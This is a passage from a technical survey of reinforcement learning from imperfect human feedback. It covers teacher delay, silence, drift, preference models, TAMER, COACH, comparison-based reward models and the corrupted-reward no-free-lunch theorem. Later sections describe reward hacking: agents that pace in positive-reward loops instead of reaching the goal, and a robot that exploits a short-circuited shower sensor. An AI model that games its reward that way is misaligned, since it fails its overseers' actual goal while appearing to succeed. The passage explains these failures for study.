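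Suppose the corridor teacher is never wrong but always one step late. Her "good" for a step to the right is then credited to the agent's next step. If that step was also to the right, the label is still correct, so her effective consistency is the probability that the agent repeats its last direction. For an agent that always goes right, this is 1. For an untrained agent that tosses a coin before each step, it is 0.5, so her correct judgements give it no information. For an agent that alternates between left and right, it is 0, so every label is wrong. Delay is most harmful early in training, when the agent's behaviour is most erratic and it needs the feedback most.

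Knox and Stone's TAMER handles delayed ratings by spreading each one over the last few steps, in proportion to the probability that the person was reacting to each step. Other researchers design their experiments to avoid the problem. In the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, the character stood still after each move to give the teacher time to respond. In another study, crowdworkers rating button-pressing saw the next clip only after they had answered. Both designs remove the time pressure that causes delay errors, so neither study can measure how large those errors are.

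Thomaz and colleagues found that people also rewarded actions that had not happened yet, which is harder to handle. Participants could click on an object to show that a reward concerned it, and the instructions described all rewards as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it stood on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. The learning algorithm ignored the clicks and credited each reward to what had just happened. Spreading a rating over past steps does not help with rewards meant for future actions. Cederborg and colleagues mention a 2012 algorithm by Knox and others that can use such rewards, but the standard error models do not account for them.

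### What silence means

With a constant *L*, silence carries no information, since the teacher is equally likely to stay silent after a good step and a bad one. But a real teacher's silence may depend on whether the step was right. Suppose she comments on 90% of wrong steps but only half of the right ones, because she sees no need to confirm the obvious. If the agent initially gives a step a 50% chance of being right, her silence should raise that to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. An agent that assumes a constant *L* stays at 50%.

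Cederborg and colleagues tested whether instructions change what people's silence means. Their 26 volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average they stayed silent after 30% of the actions. They first judged videos from two boards without any instruction about silence. The researchers then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so they would look unfamiliar.

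The researchers then trained agents that combined the game's reward with each set of feedback, and recorded their average score over 1,000 training games.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

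The instruction that silence means approval made people's feedback less useful on both boards. The published margins of error, between about 1 and 6 points for the human groups, are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 30 learning runs from each teacher's data came from 30 different teachers. People also always received the special instructions last, after they had already judged the same games once. But the two groups had the same order and the same videos, so these problems affect the comparison between them less.

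The simulated teacher unexpectedly did worse than the people who were given no special instruction. It made no errors from carelessness or fatigue, but it knew only one winning strategy and labelled every departure from it bad, including moves that would have won in a different way. People accepted several good strategies. *C*, which measures agreement with the optimal behaviour, is therefore ambiguous when a task has more than one optimal policy, as many do. Even a program that stores a correct solution can make systematic errors, because it can agree perfectly with one optimal policy while wrongly penalising the others.

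### Drifting standards and personal scales

In the repeated-clip experiment, the robot's behaviour stayed the same throughout the half-hour session, but 74 of the 90 crowdworkers gave a different average rating in the second half, by more than 0.05 for binary answers (on a scale from 0 to 1) or 0.5 on the 11-point scale. Of the 74, 48 became more generous and 26 harsher. Some of these shifts are due to chance, since with the inconsistency measured above, random error alone would move a binary average that far in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. When Yu and colleagues ran a significance test on each worker's answers and corrected for the number of tests, 15 of the 45 binary raters and 27 of the 45 scalar raters showed a significant change.

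The amount of feedback also drifts during training. Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, with many participants reaching about one reward per action by the third quarter. They had expected it to fall as the novelty wore off, but participants said they had gradually realised their feedback was working. Cederborg and colleagues cite a study by Isbell and others, also from 2006, in which people stopped praising an agent once it seemed to have learned the task. Some of this drift is sensible teaching, since people may judge an action against what the agent usually does. Whether or not the drift is sensible, an agent will misinterpret the feedback if it gives a teacher's "good" the same value at the start and end of training.

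People also differ from each other. Yu and colleagues compared every pair of crowdworkers within each group and found that their answer patterns differed significantly in 58% of the pairs who gave binary feedback and 84% of the pairs who gave scores.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that trains a reward model to rank clips in the order of a person's ratings. Eight participants rated clips of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target and a one-legged hopper. They could use as many rating classes as they liked, add a new lowest class if a worse clip turned up later, and skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only a single clip in a class. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns, which a simulated rater would not do.

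Not all of this last difference is error, because the researchers had told participants to prefer slow, controlled arm movements, and a person can apply that standard in a way that the coded return does not reflect. R4 was much less sensitive to the variation than an earlier rating method. Agents trained on its reward models reached an average return of about 1,410 on the hopper, against 724 for the earlier method, and did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. However, the study had only eight participants, six of whom had a background in machine learning or AI.

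A seven from one person may mean the same as a five from another, so pooling their scores can create errors that neither person made. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts users into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each group. This approach separates disagreement between groups from noise within one person's labels, but it does not cover a person whose standard changes over time.

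### Close calls, lapses and simulated teachers

A teacher who compares two clips needs no fixed scale, but she can still choose the worse one. The usual model for this is the Bradley–Terry rule, also called the Boltzmann choice rule. It gives the probability that she prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ⁰ as

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\beta R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\beta R(\sigma^0)}}$$

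where *R*(σ) is the total reward in the clip and β sets how sharply she discriminates. With β = 0 she guesses, and with a very large β she always picks the better clip. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use the common version without β, in which the scale of the learned reward does the same job.

In the corridor, a four-step walk earns 7, a six-step walk earns 5, and failing to arrive earns −10. With β = 1, the teacher prefers the four-step walk to the six-step walk 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, that falls to 55%, but she still prefers the four-step walk to the failed episode 85% of the time. Mistakes become rarer as the gap in return between two clips grows, and a constant *C* cannot capture this. The better clip is always more likely to be preferred, so the errors average out.

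The rule can go wrong in two ways. It counts only the rewards within a clip, so it predicts that a teacher is equally likely to prefer a step right or a step left from cell 3, although a teacher who looks ahead would always pick the step right. It also gives gross mistakes almost no probability. With β = 1, the chance of preferring the failed episode to the straight walk is about one in 24 million, but a labeller who is occasionally distracted will make such mistakes more often.

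B-Pref, a set of simulated teachers that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2021, models some of the missing behaviour. Each of its five imperfect teachers starts from the true coded reward.

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Follows the choice rule with a finite β |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to rewards early in the clip, so the end counts most |
| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, then reverses the answer with a fixed probability |
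| Skipping | Gives no answer when neither clip earns enough reward |
| Indifferent | Calls the clips equal when their totals are close |

The mistaken teacher is the simplest model of short attention. If a person looks away during a fifth of the clips and guesses, half of those guesses are wrong, which gives an error rate of 0.1. The myopic teacher models a fading memory of how the clip began. Suppose one clip earns 5, 0 and 0 in its three steps and another earns 0, 0 and 4. If each reward is multiplied by 0.8 for every step before the last, the first clip counts as 3.2 and the second as 4, so the teacher picks the worse clip every time. The myopic teacher is the only one of the five that can consistently prefer the worse of two clips.

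The skipping teacher improves on constant *L*, because its silence depends on what it has seen. It still stays silent for only one reason.

### Misunderstanding the task

A person who pays full attention and answers consistently can still be wrong. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who does not know the joint limits of a robot arm. She approves of the most direct path to an object, although it would force the arm into an unsafe or impossible position. Her other feedback is correct.

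They describe such errors with a corruption function Γ, an idea they take from work by Everitt and others on corrupted reward signals. If *F*\*(*s*, *a*) is the feedback a correct teacher would give for action *a* in state *s*, the agent receives

$$F(s,a) = \Gamma(F^*(s,a))$$

Taken literally, this is too narrow for the paper's own example. A function that depends only on whether the feedback is "good" or "bad" can keep both labels, swap them, make both "good" or make both "bad". To be wrong only near a joint limit, Γ must also depend on the state and the action. The paper's algorithm allows for this, since its estimate of the reverse mapping takes both as inputs.

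In their simulations, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose a share of states at random and made the teacher correct only in those. A teacher who is always right in 80% of states and always wrong in the rest has the same average consistency, 0.8, as one who mislabels at random 20% of the time in every state. With the second teacher, the majority of 25 labels for the same action is wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. With the first, the majority is still wrong in one state out of five, however many labels the agent collects.

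A systematic error can do lasting harm even if the teacher doesn't make it every time. Suppose the teacher who overlooks the joint limit approves the direct path 90% of the time and the correct detour 80% of the time. On a scale of −1 to +1, the wrong action averages 0.8 and the right one 0.6. The error rate is 0.2 for the right action (*e*₊) and 0.9 for the wrong one (*e*₋), so the multiplier 1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋ is −0.1 and the order reverses. Collecting more labels makes the agent more likely to choose the wrong action. The probability that the wrong action has more approvals is 62% with ten labels for each action and about 97% with a hundred.

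Kharyal and colleagues derive a similar condition for ratings with several classes. Their ranking method, R4, can recover the true order from noisy ratings if better clips still receive higher ratings on average. In one simulated test, they moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class, with equal probability. R4 performed about as well with 80% of the ratings moved as the earlier method did with 10%. This is good evidence that R4 resists random error, but the test didn't cover systematic error, such as ratings that are all too high for one kind of behaviour.

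### Which model fits which flaw

| Observed flaw | Closest common model | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses of attention | Constant *C*; the mistaken teacher | Lapses that come in runs |
| Inconsistency over close calls | The choice rule | Judgements about prospects beyond the clip |
| A lean towards praise | Unequal error rates; a confusion matrix | Encouragement that varies with the agent's progress |
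| Delay | Spreading a rating over recent steps | Rewards for coming actions |
| Silence | Constant *L*; the skipping teacher | Silence whose meaning depends on the person or the instructions |
| Misunderstanding of the task | A corruption function that depends on state and action | Where the misunderstanding lies, which has to come from other information |

Drift is missing from the table because none of these models covers it. A fixed *C*, β or confusion matrix describes a teacher whose behaviour stays the same throughout the session. Knox and Stone's schedule, which reduces the influence of feedback over time, limits the harm a tiring teacher can do, but it discounts good and bad feedback alike, whether or not the teacher has changed. The models also leave out how teachers react to the learner, as does a simulated teacher that takes its answers from a coded reward. In the kitchen study,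 people stopped giving object rewards when these seemed to have no effect and gave more ordinary rewards when they saw progress.

Many algorithms have been tested only with simulated teachers. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm on people other than the authors. Of the studies with human participants, 41% included non-experts, and none gave sufficient demographic information about them. In Muslimani and Taylor's own experiment with 16 people, human preferences worked about as well as simulated ones on one of the two tasks, balancing a simulated pole on a cart. But they had chosen tasks that needed no more than 48 comparisons, and 12 of the 16 participants had expertise in AI or machine learning. They also cite a 2024 study by Metcalf and colleagues that found discrepancies between simulated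 and human feedback.

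## Learning when the human supplies all the reward

An agent that learns only from a person's feedback relies on an assumption about what the feedback means. When the corridor teacher says "good" after a step right from cell 3, she may mean that right is always the correct direction there, or that the step was better than the agent's recent behavior. She may also be awarding a point for the agent to add to its total. A teacher who means one of these can mislead an agent designed for another, even if she never makes a mistake.

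### "Good" as a lasting judgement

TAMER treats the trainer's rating as a label for the action she rated. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, reason that the trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects, so the agent doesn't need to. The agent can use supervised learning to fit a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) to her ratings, then take the action with the highest predicted rating. This is learning with a discount factor of γ = 0.

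Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out the algorithm. On each step, the agent checks whether a rating *h* has arrived. If one has, the agent spreads it over recent steps as described earlier, with a share *c*ᵢ for step *i*. It then adjusts the weights **w** of its model to reduce the gap between the rating and its own prediction:

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\Big(h - \sum_i c_i \hat H(s_i,a_i)\Big)\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}(s_i,a_i)$$

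Here **f**(*s*, *a*) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and *Ĥ* is their sum weighted by **w**. In Mountain Car, where a step lasted about 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone assumed that a rating referred to a moment 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with all moments in that range equally likely. If a rating arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. If no rating arrives, the agent does not update the model, because the trainer may have looked away or may have been satisfied and left.

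The agent needs no random exploration as long as the trainer knows the task. Each "bad" lowers an action's predicted reward, and once another action has a higher prediction, the agent tries that one. This fails for actions whose value the trainer doesn't know.

A TAMER agent's choice depends only on how its predictions rank the actions in a state, so it can still learn from a teacher who leans towards praise. The lenient teacher from the previous section gave labels that averaged +0.9 for a step right and −0.3 for a step left, and an agent trained on them would still go straight to the goal. An agent trained by the teacher who is wrong about cell 4 would not, because her labels reverse the ranking there.

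Nine people each trained a Tetris agent after two practice runs. By the third game, their agents were clearing an average of about 66 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's own reward.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
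| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The best methods eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as the TAMER agents, but they had learned nothing by the time those agents peaked. The TAMER agents plateaued partly because most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, thinking they could not teach the agent to play any better. Without new ratings, the policy stayed the same.

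The Mountain Car results were closer. Knox and Stone compared TAMER agents trained by 19 people with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, one tuned for total reward over 3 episodes and the other for total reward over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the version tuned for 3 episodes throughout. They beat the version tuned for 20 only in the first five episodes, after which the two were about equal. The agents of the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those of the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20. A human-only agent's final performance therefore depends heavily on who trains it.

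These agents relied on features designed by hand. Deep TAMER, which Garrett Warnell and colleagues published in 2018, used a deep neural network instead. It learned to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images with about 15 minutes of human feedback.

### "Good" as better than usual

TAMER's model has no input for how the agent has been behaving. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's feedback depends on that behaviour. The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took an unnecessarily long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. Participants knew which kind of dog they had, and rated every step on a slider from −50 to +50.

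The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. It behaved according to its label for two episodes, and in the third every dog took the long way round. All participants therefore rated the same action in the same state, the first step of that path, and only the dog's history differed. On average, participants with a "bad" dog praised the step (+9.8), while those with an "alright" or "good" dog punished it (−18.3 and −10.8). The "bad" group differed significantly from both other groups, but the difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant.

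MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the agent does in that state:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s), \qquad V_\pi(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,Q_\pi(s,a')$$

In cell 3 of the corridor, with γ = 1 and no step limit, an agent that moves left or right with equal probability in every cell has a value of 2 for stepping right and −8 for stepping left. The average is −3, so the advantage of stepping right is 5. For an agent that always goes right, stepping right has a value of 9, which is also the average, so its advantage is 0. A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage therefore strongly praises the first agent for stepping right but gives the second no feedback.

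The experiment gives stronger evidence that human feedback depends on the policy than that it matches the advantage. When an "alright" dog repeats its usual path, it does neither better nor worse than usual, so the advantage of its first step is 0. But its trainers gave the lowest average rating of the three groups, perhaps because they were punishing a lack of progress.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), needs no model of the teacher. Each verdict *f* changes the parameters θ of the policy directly:

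$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise raises its probability and criticism lowers it. Dividing by π(*a* | *s*) compensates for the agent receiving more feedback on actions it takes often. For example, if the probability of going right in cell 3 is 1/(1 + *e*^−θ) and starts at 50%, a single "good" for going right with α = 1 raises it to 62%.

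If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the agent converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. This still holds if the teacher adds the same constant to her feedback for every action in a state, so being equally generous to all of them does no harm here either. But the advantage depends on the agent's policy, which the teacher can only estimate by watching the agent. If she misjudges that policy, she will give the wrong feedback even if she understands the task perfectly.

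MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applied each piece of feedback to the action taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier, and gave progressively less weight to the actions before that. COACH learned each of the five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed to learn the two that combined simpler ones.

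The researchers traced some of TAMER's trouble to a mismatch between what the trainer meant by weak praise and how TAMER used it. The trainer taught the robot to stay put near a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a high rating, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed put, but when the trainer gave it one more reward, it drove off. That single reward was smaller than the rating TAMER had learned to predict, so the predicted rating for staying fell below the one for driving. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely. The trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that suit COACH, so the comparison shows that this failure can happen, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

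### A choice as a comparison of totals

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare clips instead of rating actions. Their method assumes that a person adds up the reward in each clip and tends to choose the larger total, following the Bradley–Terry rule from the previous section. A neural network *r̂* estimates the reward of each step. The rule turns the estimated totals into a predicted probability *P̂* for each possible answer, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gave the person's actual answer a low probability:

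$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

The label μ is (1, 0) if she chose the first clip, (0, 1) if she chose the second and (½, ½) if she called them equal. The system discards pairs that she could not compare. If the estimated totals are 2 and 1, the network gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if she chooses that clip. If she chooses the other, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the two totals towards each other.

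The researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random guesses, which limits the effect of a slip. Under the plain rule, the corridor teacher's one-in-24-million slip would produce a loss of about 17, enough to distort the reward model. With the allowance for guessing, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, so the loss cannot exceed 3.

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts and trains on the estimated rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
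2. The system takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

Several reward models, trained on different samples of the answers, predict which clip in each candidate pair the person will prefer, and the person sees the pairs for which the predictions differ most. On some tasks, this made learning worse than choosing pairs at random. Continuing to ask questions during training mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips had given the reward model little evidence about such behaviour.

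On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, training on 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

The study also compared people with a simulated teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient. On most Atari games, people did as well as the simulated teacher or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. But people did better than the simulated teacher with a four-legged robot, where they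 had instructions to prefer an upright posture. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent outperformed an ordinary learner trained on the game's score.

The results with human feedback come from single runs, while those with simulated feedback average three or five runs, so small differences mean little. For two of the robot tasks, a researcher answered the questions instead of a contractor. Researchers also supplied the feedback to train a one-legged robot to do a backflip, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

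Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the level of the reward, because adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In the corridor, a reward of +1 for right and −1 for left predicts the same choices as +2 for right and 0 for left. Christiano and colleagues fixed the level by shifting the estimated rewards to an average of zero. The level matters a great deal when the agent can decide when an episode ends, because a step left and back earns nothing under the first pair of rewards and 2 under the second.

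### The loop that pays

With evaluative feedback, the teacher sets the level. Suppose she gives +1 for a step right and, because she doesn't want to be harsh, only −0.5 for a step left. She ranks the directions correctly in every cell. Suppose also that episodes no longer have a ten-step limit and end only at the goal, and that an ordinary reinforcement learner uses her feedback as its reward.

The straight walk earns 4. But from cell 4, the agent can step left and then right, returning to cell 4 with a net reward of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. With γ = 1, repeating this loop forever earns more than any finite reward for reaching the goal, so the agent never finishes.

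A lower discount factor makes later praise worth less. From cell 4, pacing forever has a value of (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²), while stepping into the goal has a value of 1.

| Discount factor γ | Step into the goal | Pace forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

Above γ ≈ 0.82, pacing back and forth gives the agent a higher return than reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, the teacher would have to reward the final step with almost 25 points to make reaching the goal the better choice. The environment reward creates no such loop because every step short of the goal earns −1. A TAMER agent also avoids the loop because, with γ = 0, it compares only the immediate rewards of +1 and −0.5.

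Knox and Stone's 2012 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* named this the positive circuits problem. They had noticed that earlier systems trained by people used unusually low discount factors, such as 0.7 or 0.75, and that nobody had explained why. With coded rewards, discount factors are rarely below 0.9. They had also found that 45 of 46 trainers in earlier TAMER experiments gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other trainer gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward although their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

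### Experiments on discounting and episodes

To test the explanation, Knox and Stone took the reward models of 19 Mountain Car trainers and trained new agents on them with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Episodes ended at the goal or after 400 steps. With γ = 1, none of the 19 agents ever reached the goal, and with γ = 0.99, only one did. Yet every model predicted more human reward per episode for the γ = 1 agent than for the γ = 0 agent, so the γ = 1 agents were failing at the task while doing well on the reward they were trained to maximize.

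The original trainers had taught short-sighted agents, though, and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. In a second experiment, 42 online workers each taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, with the discount factor γ fixed beforehand. The agent learned a model of the trainer's reward and replanned over the whole maze about 40 times per step, so its behaviour closely followed its current reward model. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Each group had only 7 to 10 trainers, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant.

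Trainers did adapt. At γ = 0, all of them gave more positive reward than negative, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more negative than positive. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total, including half of those from mostly negative trainers. People seem to find it hard to avoid every such loop, even when the agent's behaviour pushes them to.

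In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) changed the task so that an agent reaching the goal returned to the start and kept collecting reward without the episode ending. In the corridor, this makes the lenient teacher's advice good at any discount factor, because always going right earns 1 per step and pacing averages only 0.25. In the maze experiment, which had 107 trainers, success no longer fell as γ rose, except for a drop at γ = 1, which is a poor choice for a task without an end.

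A short-sighted agent can succeed in both versions, but far-sighted agents coped better when Knox and Stone changed the starting cell or blocked the best route. They started each successful agent from each of ten cells off the best route, where it might have had no feedback. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from every cell, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. With the best route blocked, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The far-sighted agents had learned something about where the goal was, while the others had mostly learned a route. Some of the difference may come from how much of the maze each agent had explored.

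This success depended on planning over the whole maze, which is impossible in a large task. In another experiment with γ = 0.99, Knox and Stone used an agent that mainly updated its estimates for nearby cells, as Q-learning and many other algorithms do. It took a median of 250 steps to first find the goal, compared with 70 for the full planner. They suspect that the trainers' tendency to praise is again the cause. All estimates start at zero, so generous reward would make familiar cells look better than unvisited ones, and the agent would keep returning to them. Removing the end of the episode therefore solves the problem only for an agent that plans well.

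### Newer methods and signals from the brain

TAMER, Deep TAMER and COACH are now mostly of historical interest. The reward model trained on comparisons has lasted better and became the basis for training language models on human preferences. Outside language, several methods from 2025 and 2026 also use a reward model, including R4 and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, which the previous section described. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* combines several kinds of input. *CueLearner*, which uses directional hints, is an exception.

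Another line of work uses feedback that people give involuntarily. When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains produce an error-related potential, a characteristic voltage change that electroencephalography (EEG) can detect through electrodes on the scalp. They don't have to press a button or interrupt what they are doing. Earlier systems mostly treated the signal as binary. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) used a neural network to estimate the probability *p* that the viewer had perceived an error, and gave the agent a reward of 1 − *p*.

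This reward is never negative. If it were the only reward for a far-sighted agent in a task that ends at the goal, it would recreate the corridor loop in an extreme form, because the agent could earn up to 1 per step indefinitely through any harmless movement. Kim's agent also received environment rewards for events such as success and collisions, so the system belongs to the supplemented setting.

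A simulated robot arm had to move a can across a cluttered table, preferably keeping a comfortable distance from the other objects. Agents trained with brain signals outperformed those trained with only a sparse environment reward, and often came close to those trained with a detailed hand-designed reward. Results varied between the 12 people whose recordings Kim used, but a decoder only somewhat more accurate than chance was often good enough. This is consistent with random errors, which weaken the average reward signal without reversing it.

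The recordings came from an existing dataset, in which the 12 participants watched a real robot behave in unexpected ways. Kim replayed them during training, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm itself. A live observer might respond differently, especially over a long session. If her response depends on what she expects the robot to do, it could weaken as she gets used to its mistakes, and the decoder would then detect fewer errors even though the robot had not improved.

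## Why human errors cannot be detected from human feedback alone

An agent trained on such a decoder has no way to tell a viewer who has got used to the robot's mistakes from a real improvement. The same problem affects every form of human reward when the agent has nothing to compare it with. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent receives the teacher's feedback after any corruption, and no other evidence of how good its behaviour was.
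2. Any record of feedback fits many combinations of a true reward and a corruption function, the mapping from correct feedback to received feedback.
3. Some of these combinations call for different behaviour.
4. Combinations that always produce the same feedback will also agree on all future feedback, so collecting more of it never rules any of them out.

The agent therefore needs some other reason to prefer one combination, which in practice means an assumption that its designers made.

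### Two corridors with identical feedback

In this version of the earlier corridor example, the two ends look alike to the agent. The agent starts in cell 3, and an episode ends when it reaches either end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, reaching the other end gives 0, and there is no penalty for steps. The agent never observes these rewards. Its only feedback comes from a teacher, who says "good" to every step right and "bad" to every step left. Two different worlds would produce this feedback.

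| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cell 5 | Cell 1 |
| Teacher | Always right | Always wrong, perhaps because she has mixed up the buttons |
| Feedback for a step right | "Good" | "Good" |
| Feedback for a step left | "Bad" | "Bad" |
| Best policy | Go right | Go left |

Asking the teacher the same question twice doesn't help the agent tell A from B, because she never contradicts herself in either world. More feedback doesn't help either. Suppose the agent initially believes that A is 99 times as likely as B. Each verdict is as likely in A as in B, so after a million verdicts A is still 99 times as likely. Going right is then a sensible choice, but the agent's confidence in it comes entirely from the initial belief.

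If the agent reaches the right end with probability *p* and the left end otherwise, its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy for that world, averages 10(1 − *p*) in A and 10*p* in B. The two always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Tossing a coin gives the best guarantee, an average regret of 5 in either world, which is still half the maximum.

A teacher is unlikely to be wrong about everything, but the problem arises even with a single doubtful judgement. If she approves of every step to the right except the one from cell 4 into cell 5, she may have misunderstood the task, or cell 5 may contain something the agent should avoid. The agent cannot tell which from her feedback alone.

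### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general version of this result. They add a corruption function to an ordinary Markov decision process and let it differ from state to state. If the true reward in state *s* is *Ṙ*(*s*), the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = \Gamma_s(\dot R(s))$$

The agent knows only that it is in one of a class 𝓜 of such processes. The worst-case regret of a policy π, written Reg(𝓜, π, *s*₀, *t*), is the largest amount of true reward it could lose over *t* steps from state *s*₀, compared with the best policy for the process it is in.

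Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, with both ends included. If 𝓜 allows every true reward function and every corruption function on those values, then for every policy π, starting state *s*₀ and time *t*,

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\check\pi}\, \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t)$$

The maximum on the right is the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. No learning algorithm can guarantee a regret below half that value, however much feedback it collects.

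The proof pairs each process with a mirror image, much as world B mirrors world A. If a process has true reward *Ṙ* and corruption function Γ, its mirror image has

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad \Gamma^-_s(x) = \Gamma_s(1-x)$$

The class contains both the original and its mirror image, because it contains all such functions. Both produce the same observed reward, since Γ⁻ₛ(1 − *Ṙ*(*s*)) = Γₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*)). A policy's actions depend only on its observations, so it behaves identically in the two. If its total true reward is *G* in the original, it is *t* − *G* in the mirror image.

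Let *G*ₘₐₓ and *G*ₘᵢₙ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original. The highest possible total in the mirror image is *t* − *G*ₘᵢₙ. The policy's regret is *G*ₘₐₓ − *G* in the original and *G* − *G*ₘᵢₙ in the mirror image. These add up to *G*ₘₐₓ − *G*ₘᵢₙ, so the larger regret is at least half of that gap. The theorem follows by choosing the process with the largest gap. That gap is also the largest regret that any policy can have.

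Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a household robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could treat the shower reward as corrupt and bake cakes instead, but its observations are equally consistent with the shower reward being genuine and the cake reward being corrupt.

If every kind of corruption is possible, observed rewards carry no information about true ones. The theorem establishes that any method with a better guarantee must exclude some corruption functions in advance.

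### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

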